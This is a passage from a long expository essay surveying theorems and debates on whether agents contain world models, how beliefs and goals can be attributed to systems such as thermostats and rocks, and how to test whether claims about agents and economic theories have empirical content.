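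Richens and colleagues tested agents in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration, ten agents for each amount, and asked them to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. With goals of depth up to 200, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.155 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.031 for those trained on 10,000. Deeper goals barely reduced the error.

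Every agent in the experiments failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method worked anyway, which is encouraging. But the agents were built to learn an explicit model and plan with it, so the experiments show that the method can read such a model from outside, not whether agents trained without one develop it. The remaining error probably came mostly from the agents' own models. After 10,000 steps, an agent has tried each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times, and estimates from 100 tries are typically wrong by about 0.03.

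*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random. The proof then requires δ to be below one half, because a robot that tosses a coin to decide between left and right wins each of these bets at least half as often as a perfect robot does, but its choices reveal nothing about the door. Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough, each offering a choice between two sequences.

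The theorem also holds for agents that can't see which state they are in. Cifuentes points out that, oddly, an agent that does well must "know" the probabilities connecting the states even if they all look the same. Because the goals set no deadline, a blindfolded robot can achieve them by wandering at random until it has happened to push the door ten times, and it may not notice that it has succeeded. The only hard part is the first turn, when it has to bet on the door correctly. The theorem assumes the robot can do this, and it's hard to see how it could have learned to from experience. Cifuentes notes that the agent no longer has to know the probabilities if we state the goals in terms of what it observes.

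Richens and colleagues infer that there is no model-free path to general agents. "Model-free" usually describes training methods that don't build an explicit model of the environment. Their theorem allows such methods to produce a capable agent, but it implies that the agent's policy would contain enough information to reconstruct the environment. Learning the policy must therefore be at least as hard as learning a model of the environment.

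The proof shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. A robot could instead look up its first turn in a table. The table would be short for the bets about one door, but enormous for all the goals in the theorem. By Cifuentes's count, even a world with two places and two actions has on the order of 2^256 goals of depth two, a number with 78 digits. An agent that copes with all of them must work out its choices somehow, and calculating them from transition probabilities is the obvious way. This is a good reason to expect a working model inside a general agent, but it depends on the agent having limited storage, which is not one of the theorem's assumptions.

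If we assume that an agent chooses well according to its own model of the world, we can use the same questions to recover that model, even if it is mistaken. A robot that wrongly believes the door opens on 60% of pushes would switch at six. This is closer to finding out what the robot believes, but it assumes that the robot has a model and acts on it.

### What an agent has to remember

In all these theorems about goals and interventions, someone tells the agent what has changed or what it should do. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that must find out for themselves which of several worlds they are in.

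The test environment, ForkWorld, is a corridor that ends in a fork, with one goal up and another down. The agent knows which goal to reach. In one version the "up" and "down" controls work normally, and in the other they are swapped, but the agent isn't told which version it is in. An agent without memory can't reach the correct goal more than 50% of the time, because whatever it presses at the fork is right in only one version.

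Yamin and colleagues consider two worlds that call for different actions in the same place, where any nearly optimal agent is likely to pass through that place. They prove that an agent that is nearly optimal in both worlds must have different memories there depending on which world it is in. The closer the agent is to optimal, the less the two sets of memories can overlap. Here the agent does use the difference, because it chooses its action from its memory and its goal alone. But it might remember only one bit, such as whether the controls are swapped, which isn't much of a world model.

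In their experiments, an agent without memory reached its goal 19% of the time, one that could see its last three steps reached it 88% of the time, and networks with recurrent memory reached it 75 to 78% of the time. An agent that was told which version of the world it was in always succeeded. The researchers then tried to predict the version from the agents' internal states. When an agent first arrived at the fork, their predictions were no better than chance. After it had tried one arm and come back, the predictions were right at least 97% of the time for every agent with memory, but still no better than chance for the agent without.

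These results fit the general idea, but ForkWorld isn't really a case of the theorem. An agent that arrives at the fork for the first time has seen nothing that depends on the controls, so its memory can't differ between the two versions. The theorem therefore implies that no agent can be nearly optimal in both. It also doesn't explain the memoryless agent's 19%, since always pressing "up" would have given 50%. Yamin and colleagues attribute the shortfall to training, in which the two versions pushed the network in opposite directions and it often wavered at the fork.

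A second theorem concerns reading transition probabilities from an agent's memory, but it assumes most of its conclusion. Yamin and colleagues add "probe" goals, whose values are averages over what might happen at the next step, and assume that the memory is enough to estimate all these values. For example, a probe goal might score 1 if the next push opens the sticky door and 0 otherwise. The push has a 30% chance of opening the door, so the goal's value is 0.3, and assuming that we can read this value from the robot's memory is the same as assuming that we can read the probability. The theorem adds a bound on how errors in the values carry over to the probabilities.

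*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) relies on performance instead, as Wentworth's theorem does. It argues that an agent with low average regret on bet-like prediction tasks must have predictive structure in its memory. The agent with the $12 tickets is a simple example.

### Finding a model and showing that it matters

This leaves a gap between information an observer can extract and a model the agent uses. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, try to close it for neural networks by examining their internal workings. They wouldn't say a program has a model of tic-tac-toe if it predicts the next board perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves in a table.

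Li and colleagues say that a network's internal state contains a world model if a simple function, such as a weighted sum of its neurons' activity, turns that state into a simplified description of the world. The function has to be simple, because a complicated one could do all the work itself. They add three conditions against trivial cases:

- The model is **learned** if no equally simple function gives the same description from the network's input.
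- It is **emergent** if no equally simple function gives it from the output. A network trained to judge the mood of a text will naturally have information about mood inside it.
- It is **causal** if it determines some aspect of the output that varies.

The agent that bet on the coin fails the first condition. If we write each head as 1 and each tail as 0, the number of heads is the sum of the inputs, so the memory's count of heads isn't a learned model in this sense. By Wentworth's theorem, the agent must still store exactly this count.

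The third condition matters because a network could contain an accurate model in one group of neurons and compute its output entirely from another. To test whether the network uses the model, researchers change its internal state and see whether the output changes to match. Li and colleagues give the example of a network that predicted the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the review was positive or negative, and researchers could make the network write either kind of text by fixing that neuron's value.

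A similar test worked on a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When researchers altered its internal representation of the board, its predictions changed accordingly. Later studies found that the network also relied on brittle rules of thumb. Li and colleagues take such cases as evidence of a model that explains only part of the behaviour, which is probably typical.

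Richens and colleagues worry that these tests are circular, because requiring a network to respond sensibly when someone alters its internal model nearly assumes that it has a causal model. That would be a fair objection to a theorem that assumed the response, but an experimenter doesn't have to assume it, since the network may fail to respond sensibly.

Li and colleagues' definition covers the current state of the world but not the effects of actions, which Richens and colleagues recover. To combine the two approaches, we could use bets to find that the robot acts as if the door opens on 30% of pushes, look for that number inside the robot, and change it to 60%. If the robot then switches sides at six successes instead of three, it was using the number.

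## Can every system be described as having beliefs and goals?

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) argued that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it really does have beliefs. He saw that this might count too many things as believers. We could describe a lectern as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. A rational agent with this belief and desire would keep still, as the lectern does.

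Dennett excludes the lectern because describing it as having a belief and a desire doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict. We knew that the lectern would do nothing, and we chose its belief and desire to fit.

### Predicting by belief and desire

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we work from its materials and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, we assume that it works as its maker intended, so we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time without asking whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to want, and what it ought to believe given where it is and what it has seen, then predict that it will act accordingly.

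The intentional stance is useful for predicting a chess computer's moves. A typical position has many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are any good, so assuming that the computer wants to win rules out most of the legal options. Few of us could predict its moves from the physics of its circuits.

A thermostat is a borderline case. We could say it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer. But if we connected the same device to other equipment, it could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so little about the device itself makes its "belief" one about temperature. Dennett imagines giving it a way to see when occupants are shivering, some knowledge of geography, and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs the device could do and makes it harder to interpret its states as about anything but heat and this room.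 He thinks people differ from thermostats only in degree, though the difference is enormous.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter condition. A single mechanical explanation covers everything the thermostat does, so we gain nothing by adding beliefs. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and probably no single chemical explanation covers all of these behaviours and nothing else. Saying that the animal wants food does cover exactly these behaviours, so the description is justified.

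Both tests compare the intentional description with a physical one, so the answer seems to depend on how good we are at physics. Dennett considers Martians who can predict the movement of every particle on Wall Street. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors by telephone, they foresee the exact motion of his fingers. But if that is all they see, they miss the fact that countless other finger movements, by him or another broker, would have had the same effect on the market. This pattern exists whether or not the Martians need it to make predictions. In Dennett's view, we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective matter.

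### What does a thermostat believe?

Virgo and colleagues ask when an observer can attribute beliefs to a system without contradiction. They don't require the attribution to predict better than physics does. Their answer is meant to improve on the good regulator theorem, in which a fixed response counts as a model.

The agent is a deterministic machine with a set of internal states and two rules. One rule picks an action from the current state, and the other picks the next state from the current state and the latest sensor reading. The environment is a second deterministic machine, which takes the agent's action and returns a reading while its own state changes.

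Suppose a thermostat has two internal states, "on" and "off", that control a heater. At each step the room warms by one degree if the heater is on and cools by one degree if it is off. The thermostat then senses only whether the new temperature is at least 22, at most 19, or in between. It switches to "off" in the first case and "on" in the second, and otherwise stays as it is.

The observer chooses a good set, the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. For our thermostat, it contains every combination in which the room is between 19 and 25 degrees. A regulating set is a non-empty subset of the good set that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. The agent is a good regulator if such a set exists. Our thermostat is a good regulator because, if the room starts at 19 degrees with the heater on, it warms to 22, cools to 19 and repeats the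 cycle forever.

The observer can now read beliefs off the regulating set R. When the agent is in state x, it believes that the environment is in one of the states that occur together with x in R:

ψ(x) = all y such that (x, y) is in R.

| Thermostat's state | Believed temperature, if R is the cycle | Believed temperature, if R is as large as possible |
|---|---|---|
| On | 19, 20 or 21 | 19 to 24 |
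| Off | 20, 21 or 22 | 20 to 25 |

These beliefs change as a careful reasoner's would. In the middle column, when the heater is on, the thermostat believes that the room is at 19, 20 or 21. One step later the room must be at 20, 21 or 22. If the sensor then shows at least 22, only 22 is left, and the thermostat goes to "off". In that state it believes that 20, 21 and 22 are all possible, so it has forgotten that the sensor ruled out 20 and 21. Virgo and colleagues allow a reasoner to drop information it doesn't need, but not to rule out a temperature that the evidence leaves open.

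The theorem is that an agent regulates, with a given good set and regulating set R, if and only if the beliefs and goals read off from those sets meet three conditions: the beliefs update consistently, they always imply that the goal is met, and in at least one internal state they aren't contradictory. The proof is short because each condition on beliefs restates a condition on R. For example, the pair of machines never leaves R when the next state of the environment is always among those that R pairs with the agent's next state, which is also the condition for the beliefs to update consistently.

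Since this is an "if and only if", attributing beliefs to the thermostat rules out exactly what calling it a regulator rules out. If we connect it backwards, so that it heats a warm room and lets a cold one cool, the temperature leaves the range of 19 to 25 from every starting point. No regulating set exists, so the observer can't interpret the thermostat as having this goal and believing that it is met. But if the observer may choose the good set after watching, she can include every combination that the machines pass through from the start. These combinations also form a regulating set, so the backwards thermostat counts as succeeding at making a hot room hotter. Shah used much the same method to fit a utility function to any policy.

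Even with a fixed goal, the beliefs may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one internal state, so its belief never changes. That belief is the whole regulating set, however complicated the set may be. Under the theorem, a detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects also has beliefs, but these change with what the detective finds out.

The model also need not describe the agent's true surroundings. The theorem guarantees that we can interpret a regulator as having beliefs about the environment it regulates, but a simpler model may fit too, and the modelled environment can even be imaginary. Our thermostat could also control a tank in which a pump raises the water by a centimetre at each step, so an observer can consistently attribute beliefs about water to it even while it hangs on a living-room wall.

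Virgo and colleagues see this permissiveness as a strength. Researchers in artificial life have built many agents that work without any apparent model, so it would be false to say that every regulator has a substantial one. Under Virgo and colleagues' theorem, these apparent counterexamples have trivial models, and the theorem doesn't need to assume that the regulator is as simple as possible. They reject Conant and Ashby's advice that engineers should always start by building a model, which their theorem doesn't support. They think the doorstop and the detective differ in how "intertwined" each is with its environment, but they don't yet have a way to measure this.

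### The free energy principle

Virgo and colleagues began partly from an attempt to understand the free energy principle, an idea from neuroscience that attributes something like belief to anything that persists. They don't know whether there is a precise relationship between their result and the principle. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) ask what things must do if they exist, and present this as a reversal of a biologist's question about what things must do in order to exist.

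To exist, in this sense, a thing needs a boundary called a Markov blanket. This is a set of variables that separates inside from outside statistically, so that once we know their values, the inside gives no further information about the outside. A cell's blanket includes its surface, which senses, and the filaments beneath it, which act. The thing must also last, meaning that the probabilities of its states settle down over some period. It then tends to move towards its more probable states, apart from a circulating motion that leaves the probabilities unchanged.

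The principle redescribes this tendency as inference. The surprisal of a state is −ln of its probability, so unlikely states have high surprisal. Free energy adds a penalty for inaccurate beliefs:

free energy = surprisal + (distance between the thing's belief about the outside and the correct probabilities).

Suppose a barnacle is wet half the time, and when it is wet the tide is in 80% of the time. The surprisal of being wet is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If we attribute to the wet barnacle a belief that the tide is equally likely to be in or out, the distance is 0.22 and the free energy is 0.92. If we instead attribute to it a belief that the tide is 80% likely to be in, the distance is zero and the free energy is 0.69.

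Friston and colleagues define a system's belief so that it is always correct. They let the system's most likely internal state stand for the probabilities of the outside states, given what the system senses. The distance between the belief and those probabilities is then always zero, so free energy equals surprisal. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) derives the equality from the definition in the same way. A barnacle that tends towards its usual states therefore also minimises free energy, and we may say that it infers the tide. This version of the principle excludes some systems, since it requires more internal states than sensory ones, but for the systems it covers, the claim that whatever persists also infers follows from the definition.

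Defenders of the free energy principle largely agree. Friston and colleagues call it "(almost) tautological" and say that as mathematics it isn't falsifiable. They compare it with the principle of least action in physics, which lets you calculate the path of a particular ball but doesn't by itself tell you how to throw one. A scientist who commits to a specific model of what some creature expects does have a theory that can be falsified. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) argues that the comparison with least action is too generous, because some dynamical systems don't obey any such principle, so physics might not have obeyed one either. It instead compares the free energy principle with Noether's theorem, which matches symmetries with conservation laws but doesn't determine which symmetries the world has.

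Other critics dispute the mathematics. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020), Biehl, Pollock and Kanai found that proponents of the original argument had used two definitions of the Markov blanket that aren't equivalent, one based on which variables influence which and the other on statistical independence. They also gave a counterexample to the central lemma, on the reading that a thing's belief depends only on its internal state. If the belief may also depend on the sensory and active states, the lemma is trivially true, because we can set the belief equal to the correct probabilities, which is close to what the 2022 version does. Macaulay made the same kind of objection to James Mill, arguing that his claim was either false or empty.

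In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) studied the simplest systems that could satisfy the free energy principle, which are linear, noisy and weakly coupled. The principle's conditions held only in a very narrow range of cases, and these lacked the asymmetry between perception and action expected of living things. The free energy was also of little use for predicting what a system would do next, because the derivation averages over many trajectories and so discards the system's history. The paper compares this with the claim that organisms in a population maximise their fitness on average, which hardly helps predict what any one organism will do.

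Whether the principle covers everything depends on how common blankets are. Raja and colleagues argued in 2021 that some interesting systems have none. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) replies that in systems with very many variables, the probability of finding a blanket between two parts approaches 1. But the result it relies on concerns "soft" blankets, which let some influence through. The reply preserves the principle's generality, but if almost any two parts of a large system have a blanket between them, we learn very little from finding one. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) reports a related complaint that many systems seem to have several blankets. It also reports that flames and organisms are hard to fit because their boundaries move and exchange matter. It attributes these problems to the earlier focus on fixed blankets and allows blankets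 to move.

*System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) points out that even where all the mathematics holds, free energy can equal surprisal without the physical system performing any Bayesian inference. The barnacle's 80% belief is a fact about tides and wet shells. To show that the barnacle infers anything, a biologist would have to look at what happens inside it when the usual connection between tides and wet shells breaks down.

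### A rock that computes

Philosophers of mind have argued about a similar question since 1988, when Hilary Putnam claimed that every ordinary open system, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. His claim would imply that rocks have minds if having a mind requires only running the right program.

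*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) goes through the argument that it does. Radiation and gravity change a rock slightly all the time, so between 12:00 and 12:07 it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Given an automaton that alternates between states A and B, we can define "A" as any of the states the rock passes through in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes, and "B" as any of those it passes through in the second, fourth and sixth. The rock then goes through ABABABA, as the automaton requires.

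Chalmers replies that this matches only one run of the automaton. A real implementation must go from A to B however it got into A, even if a passing lorry shakes it at 12:03. It must also be able to make the transitions that didn't occur on this run, including the right responses to inputs it never received.

This restores less content than one might expect. Chalmers shows that a rock implements every automaton without inputs if it contains a reliable clock and a dial that stays where you set it. To implement an automaton with inputs, a system needs only a dial, the right outputs and a record of every input so far. A device that always prints 0, if it had such a dial and record, would count as working out whether each number is prime and then printing 0 regardless. He therefore requires the states to have separate parts, in separate places, and the system to respond correctly to every combination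 of them. A system that relies on a record of its inputs can meet this condition only if each part stores everything. With three parts, it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after a hundred steps, so no system we could ever meet will satisfy the condition this way.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, rejects the appeal to what would have happened in other circumstances, and defends the weaker claim that over a limited time every open system goes through the same sequence of states as a running program. Chalmers can accept this, since he thinks a videotape of his life also goes through the right sequence without being a mind. He and Bishop disagree about what a mind requires. To predict what a machine would do with a new input, we need the rules that Chalmers asks for, because the sequence from one old run doesn't help.

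### Which cheese does the mouse want?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure objectively whether a system has a goal. One proposal they criticize is that a mouse in a maze has the goal of eating cheese to the extent that we can predict its moves by assuming that it pursues cheese. If there is no cheese in the maze, every route is equally good, so even wandering at random is optimal. Staying still is likewise optimal for a stone that can't move. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the proposal can give such cases a score of zero. They object that zero is then also the highest possible score, so it doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal.

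They think the harder problem is saying what the goal is. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It might want cheese now or be content to eat later. Watching it run to one piece doesn't tell us which, and we can always add more candidates. But their questions suggest experiments. We could replace the cheese with a new piece, or put bread in another corner, and each result would eliminate some candidates. Some will always remain, as they do when we ask what a person wants for dinner.

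They also doubt that we can find goals by looking inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, and they conclude that networks don't encode goals directly. But the experiment shows only that one way of reading the weights fails on two artificial tasks. A network's weights determine everything it does, so running the networks on a few examples from each task would probably have told them apart.

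Rajcic and Søgaard recommend putting AI systems in realistic simulations and watching what they do, without first deciding what the systems want. They acknowledge that measures of goal-directedness may still be useful, as long as researchers state the assumptions behind them.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend the argument from goals to agency as a whole. On the definition they start from, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour in pursuit of it. They argue that each of these depends on a prior choice:

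- **Boundary.** A person feeling their way with a stick might end at the hand or at the tip of the stick.
- **Source of action.** Whether a system causes its own actions can depend on which variables we put in the causal model.
- **Goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees might have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock might aim to convince everyone that it is a rock.
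- **Adaptation.** A rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, and not if we ask whether the rule itself ever changes.

They call a set of these four choices a reference frame, and conclude that we can measure a system's agency only relative to such a frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a mathematical definition of frames and a formal proof for future work. They also leave open how to choose a frame, though they mention Dennett's idea of asking which description is most useful.

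### Relative to an observer

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that if agency depends on a frame, it belongs to the observer's perspective and can't be an objective feature of the system. Chalmers separates the choice of a description from whether the system satisfies it, but this objection conflates them. Most physical systems implement several automata, so an observer can choose which one to describe. Whether a system implements a given automaton is still an objective question, and for most automata the answer is no. Computational descriptions would be empty only if every system satisfied all of them.

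Whether a system is an agent depends on the frame, much as the distance to a station depends on where you are standing, but once that is fixed, a claim about either can be false. "There is some frame in which this rock is an agent" is empty if we may choose any frame, because we can always give the rock a goal that it meets. "This thermostat keeps the room between 19 and 25 degrees" can be false if we fix the boundary and the range beforehand. An observer who cares about the electricity bill may prefer another frame, but she will agree that a thermostat wired backwards fails in this one.

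The word "frame" comes from physics, which has rules for converting measurements between frames. A passenger walking along a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the platform, and anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one into the other. Abel and colleagues have no such rule for agency, and they call the choice of frame arbitrary. Without one, or a reason to prefer some frames, two people who disagree about whether a system is an agent may be unable to settle it unless they first agree on a frame. They can still each state their frame, make predictions and, as Dennett would have them do, compare the results.

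## How can one test whether a claim about agents has content?

We can often tell that a claim about an agent is empty before collecting any data. Six checks are useful, though each can mislead.

1. Name something the agent could do that would make the claim false. For the claim that a shopper maximises an increasing utility function, buying the bean-heavy and rice-heavy bundles at the wrong prices would do. But failing to think of an example doesn't prove that there isn't one, because some violations appear only over three or more purchases.
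2. Apply the claim to null agents, which plainly lack the property in question, such as a rock or a program that chooses at random. If they satisfy the claim too, it can't show that anything has the property. But a claim that is true of a rock may still exclude other things. No rock has ever told a lie, and most people have.
3. Check the order of "for every" and "there is". One utility function for everything an agent does is a much stronger claim than one for each thing it does. But even the stronger claim is empty if each complete history counts as a separate outcome.
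4. Replace the key word with its formal definition and reread the conclusion. "Every good regulator must be a model" becomes "the simplest optimal regulator always responds in the same way to the same state". But a definition can sound harmless and still be demanding. "Her purchases never go round in a circle" describes fewer than half of the subjects in Reinhard Sippel's experiment.
5. Fix the free parameters, then predict behaviour you haven't seen. The prediction may succeed only because it was easy, or fail because you described the options wrongly.
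6. Drop the assumptions one at a time and see whether the conclusion survives. If it survives without the assumption that people are rational, observing it is little evidence that they are. But two assumptions can do the same job, like string and tape on a parcel, which stays shut if you remove either one.

### Random shoppers and random traders

The law of demand says that people buy less of a good when its price rises. The usual derivation assumes that shoppers maximise utility, but in 1962 the economist Gary Becker argued for the law without assuming rationality. According to Dominic Ricottone's wiki page *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory*, Becker's argument relies almost entirely on the fact that a household can't spend beyond its means indefinitely. Within that limit, the household may choose however it likes, including at random.

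Suppose rice and beans both cost 1 a kilo, and each household in a city has 12 to spend. Every household picks a point on its budget line at random, so the average household buys 6 kilos of each. The price of rice then rises to 2, and we raise every income to 18 so that 6 kilos of each is still affordable. A household can now buy at most 9 kilos of rice instead of 12, so the average falls to 4.5. The city buys less rice although no household has any preference about rice. The law of demand holds for the average but not for every household, since three in eight buy more rice than before.

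The law of demand has content, because a city could violate it by buying more rice when the price rises. But a city's obeying the law gives us little reason to think that its people maximise utility. According to *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction* (Langlois 2009), the economist Israel Kirzner objected that Becker hadn't eliminated rationality, because Becker assumed that consumers take prices as given. We may still need to assume that people have purposes to explain where those prices come from.

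Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, applied the same idea to a whole market. They replaced the human traders in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both call out prices, with programs that made random bids and offers. In one version the programs could name any price. In the other, a buyer couldn't bid more than the good was worth to it, and a seller couldn't ask less than its cost. This limit was enough to raise the market's efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders achieved, to nearly 100%, which is about as high as human traders get.

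A small market suggests why. Suppose two buyers value a good at $10 and $7, and two sellers can supply it at a cost of $2 and $8. The largest possible gain is $8, which comes from the $10 buyer trading with the $2 seller and nobody else trading. If the $10 buyer trades with the $8 seller and the $7 buyer with the $2 seller, the gains are $2 and $5, or $7 in total. Traders who can't accept a loss and who continue until no trade is possible therefore achieve at least 87.5% efficiency, however foolishly they bid. Now add a buyer who values the good at $1 and a seller whose cost is $11. If traders can't accept a loss, neither newcomer can trade. Without that limit, all three buyers might buy, and the market would lose $3 overall.

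Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure and not from the traders' motives, intelligence or learning. An efficient market is therefore poor evidence that its traders are clever. But Gode and Sunder's trading programs aren't perfect null agents, because they never trade at a loss, as we would expect of a sensible trader. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicated the results and found that they also depend crucially on a subtle assumption about the market's rules that nobody had noticed. Sunder (2023) writes in *The importance of structural rationality* that some market outcomes are sensitive to how intelligent the traders are and others are not. We can learn much about the traders only from the outcomes that are sensitive to their intelligence.

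### Counting what a theory can fit

Popper suggested measuring how easily a theory can be refuted by counting the observations it can always fit. A circle can be drawn through any three points that aren't in a line, so refuting the claim that an orbit is circular takes at least four sightings. A conic section, a type of curve that includes circles and ellipses, can be drawn through any five points, so refuting the claim that an orbit is a conic section takes at least six.

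Boland argued that nobody can refute the claim that everyone maximises something. He also applied a version of this count, now often called the Popper dimension, to economic models. His *Implementing the Popper-Samuelson Demarcation in Economics* starts with a model in which a country's total spending Y is its consumption C plus other spending k, and C = bY. If b is fixed at 0.5, a single observation of Y = 100 and C = 80 refutes the model. If b is constant but unknown, we can only infer from that observation that b is 0.8, and we need another to refute the model. If b and k may both change, Boland calculates a dimension of six, so refutation takes seven observations. Even seven seems too few, because if we can reset b and k for every observation, we can always choose b = C/Y and k = Y − C, and the model fits everything.

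The number of observations needed to refute a model grows quickly as its equations become more interdependent. One of Boland's models has only three equations but a dimension of 484. He points out that refuting it would take more than a year at one observation a day.

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, from statistics, is a similar count for rules that sort cases into two classes. It is the size of the largest set of cases that the rules can sort in every possible way. For rules of the form "turn the heater on below some temperature", the dimension is 1, because we can choose the temperature to fit either answer at 15 degrees, but no choice fits "off at 15 and on at 20". If we also allow heaters that turn on above some temperature, the dimension is 2, because we can fit any answers at two temperatures but not "on, off, on" at 15, 20 and 25. If the heater may follow any rule, the dimension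 is infinite.

If the dimension is finite and a rule sorts enough randomly drawn cases correctly, it will probably do well on new cases drawn in the same way. Even a rule with one adjustable number can lack this guarantee. The rule "on when sin(a × temperature) is positive" has only a to adjust, but adjusting a can produce every pattern of answers for any number of suitably chosen temperatures.

Few economic models have a known Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, because working it out requires a proof. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, take a more practical approach. They invent data at random, subject to some basic constraints, and see how well a theory can fit them:

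restrictiveness = the theory's average error on the invented data ÷ a simple baseline's average error on the same data.

A theory that fits everything scores 0, and one that does no better than the baseline scores 1.

Measuring average error instead of exact fit can distinguish theories that exclude equally many outcomes. Suppose we observe two numbers between 0 and 1, one on Monday and one on Tuesday. One theory says that Tuesday's number is higher. Another divides the square of possible pairs into a fine chessboard and allows only pairs in the black squares. Each excludes half of the possible pairs, so Selten's measure, which counts exact fits, gives them the same score. But every pair is close to a black square, so the chessboard theory's average error is small. With a baseline that always guesses one half for both days, the first theory has a restrictiveness of about 0.30 and the chessboard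 theory about 0.02.

Fudenberg and colleagues then examined data from 179 people who had said what sure amount of money they found as good as each of 25 gambles. They measured each theory's completeness, the share of the achievable improvement over a baseline that it delivers on the real data. The baseline predicted that people would value each gamble at its average payout. Cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and the value of money, was 95% complete. Although it has just three adjustable numbers, its restrictiveness was only 0.28, so it would also have fitted most invented answers fairly well. Those answers only had to lie between the gamble's two prizes and be higher for better gambles. A rival theory, in which people dislike disappointing results, had a restrictiveness of 0.47 but was only 27% complete.

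A theory can also have more content in one setting than in another. Prospect theory's restrictiveness was 0.57 on gambles with three possible prizes and 0.83 on gambles with six. Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026) found in *Model Restrictiveness in Functional and Structural Settings* that models also appear more restrictive when they must cover a continuous range of cases. In an earlier version of their paper, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) called utility maximisation "vacuous" if preferences may depend on the menu in any way.

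A restrictive theory can still predict poorly. A model of how people play unfamiliar games, in which some players reason further ahead than others, scored 0.992 for restrictiveness but was only 44% complete. Fudenberg and colleagues report both numbers and let readers decide how to weigh them. When two theories are equally accurate, Fudenberg and colleagues prefer the more restrictive one, partly because a very flexible theory may be fitting quirks of the data that won't recur elsewhere.

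All these scores let the theorist choose the best parameters after seeing the data. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, instead draws the parameters from values that earlier studies make plausible, then scores the predictions on the same kind of gambles. Prospect theory kept 66% of its fitted completeness, expected utility 85%, and the disappointment theory 3%. Einsiedler found that the theories' formulas rule out little conceivable behaviour, whereas the usual parameter values rule out most of what the formulas allow. The formula for prospect theory without parameter values therefore leaves out much of the theory's content.

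### Is it pursuing a goal?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's comparison of stances into a calculation. They model a system both as a device, which follows a rule from what it senses to what it does, and as an agent, which chooses the best actions for some utility function, with occasional mistakes. The two kinds of description start with equal odds, and within each kind, every additional bit of length halves a description's weight. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent.

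The length penalty addresses Shah's construction, because a utility function that specifies a robot's twitching is no shorter than a description of the robot as a device.

The experiments used a simpler version, with a few goals and no penalty for length. A triangle moved around a walled grid containing four coloured balloons. When it ran in circles or turned at every wall, the calculation made a device more probable than an agent. When it went straight to a balloon, an agent was more probable by about 900 to 1. An agent was also more probable when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, the calculated probability that it was a device was 0.92, though neither description predicted its movements well.

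Whether a system looks like an agent or a device depends on which descriptions are allowed. A triangle that headed for one balloon and then turned toward another looked like a device until Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals. They also warn that if we penalise devices for computation time but let agents plan without penalty, "everything may look like an agent". To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty on the length of utility functions.

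MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it acts at random. Rajcic and Søgaard used their example of the mouse and its cheese to criticise this measure.

Suppose cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse with equal probability. The mouse can smell which, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Give cheese a utility of 1 and no cheese −1. The model of the mouse is noisily rational, so it goes towards the cheese with probability

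e^β / (e^β + e^−β),

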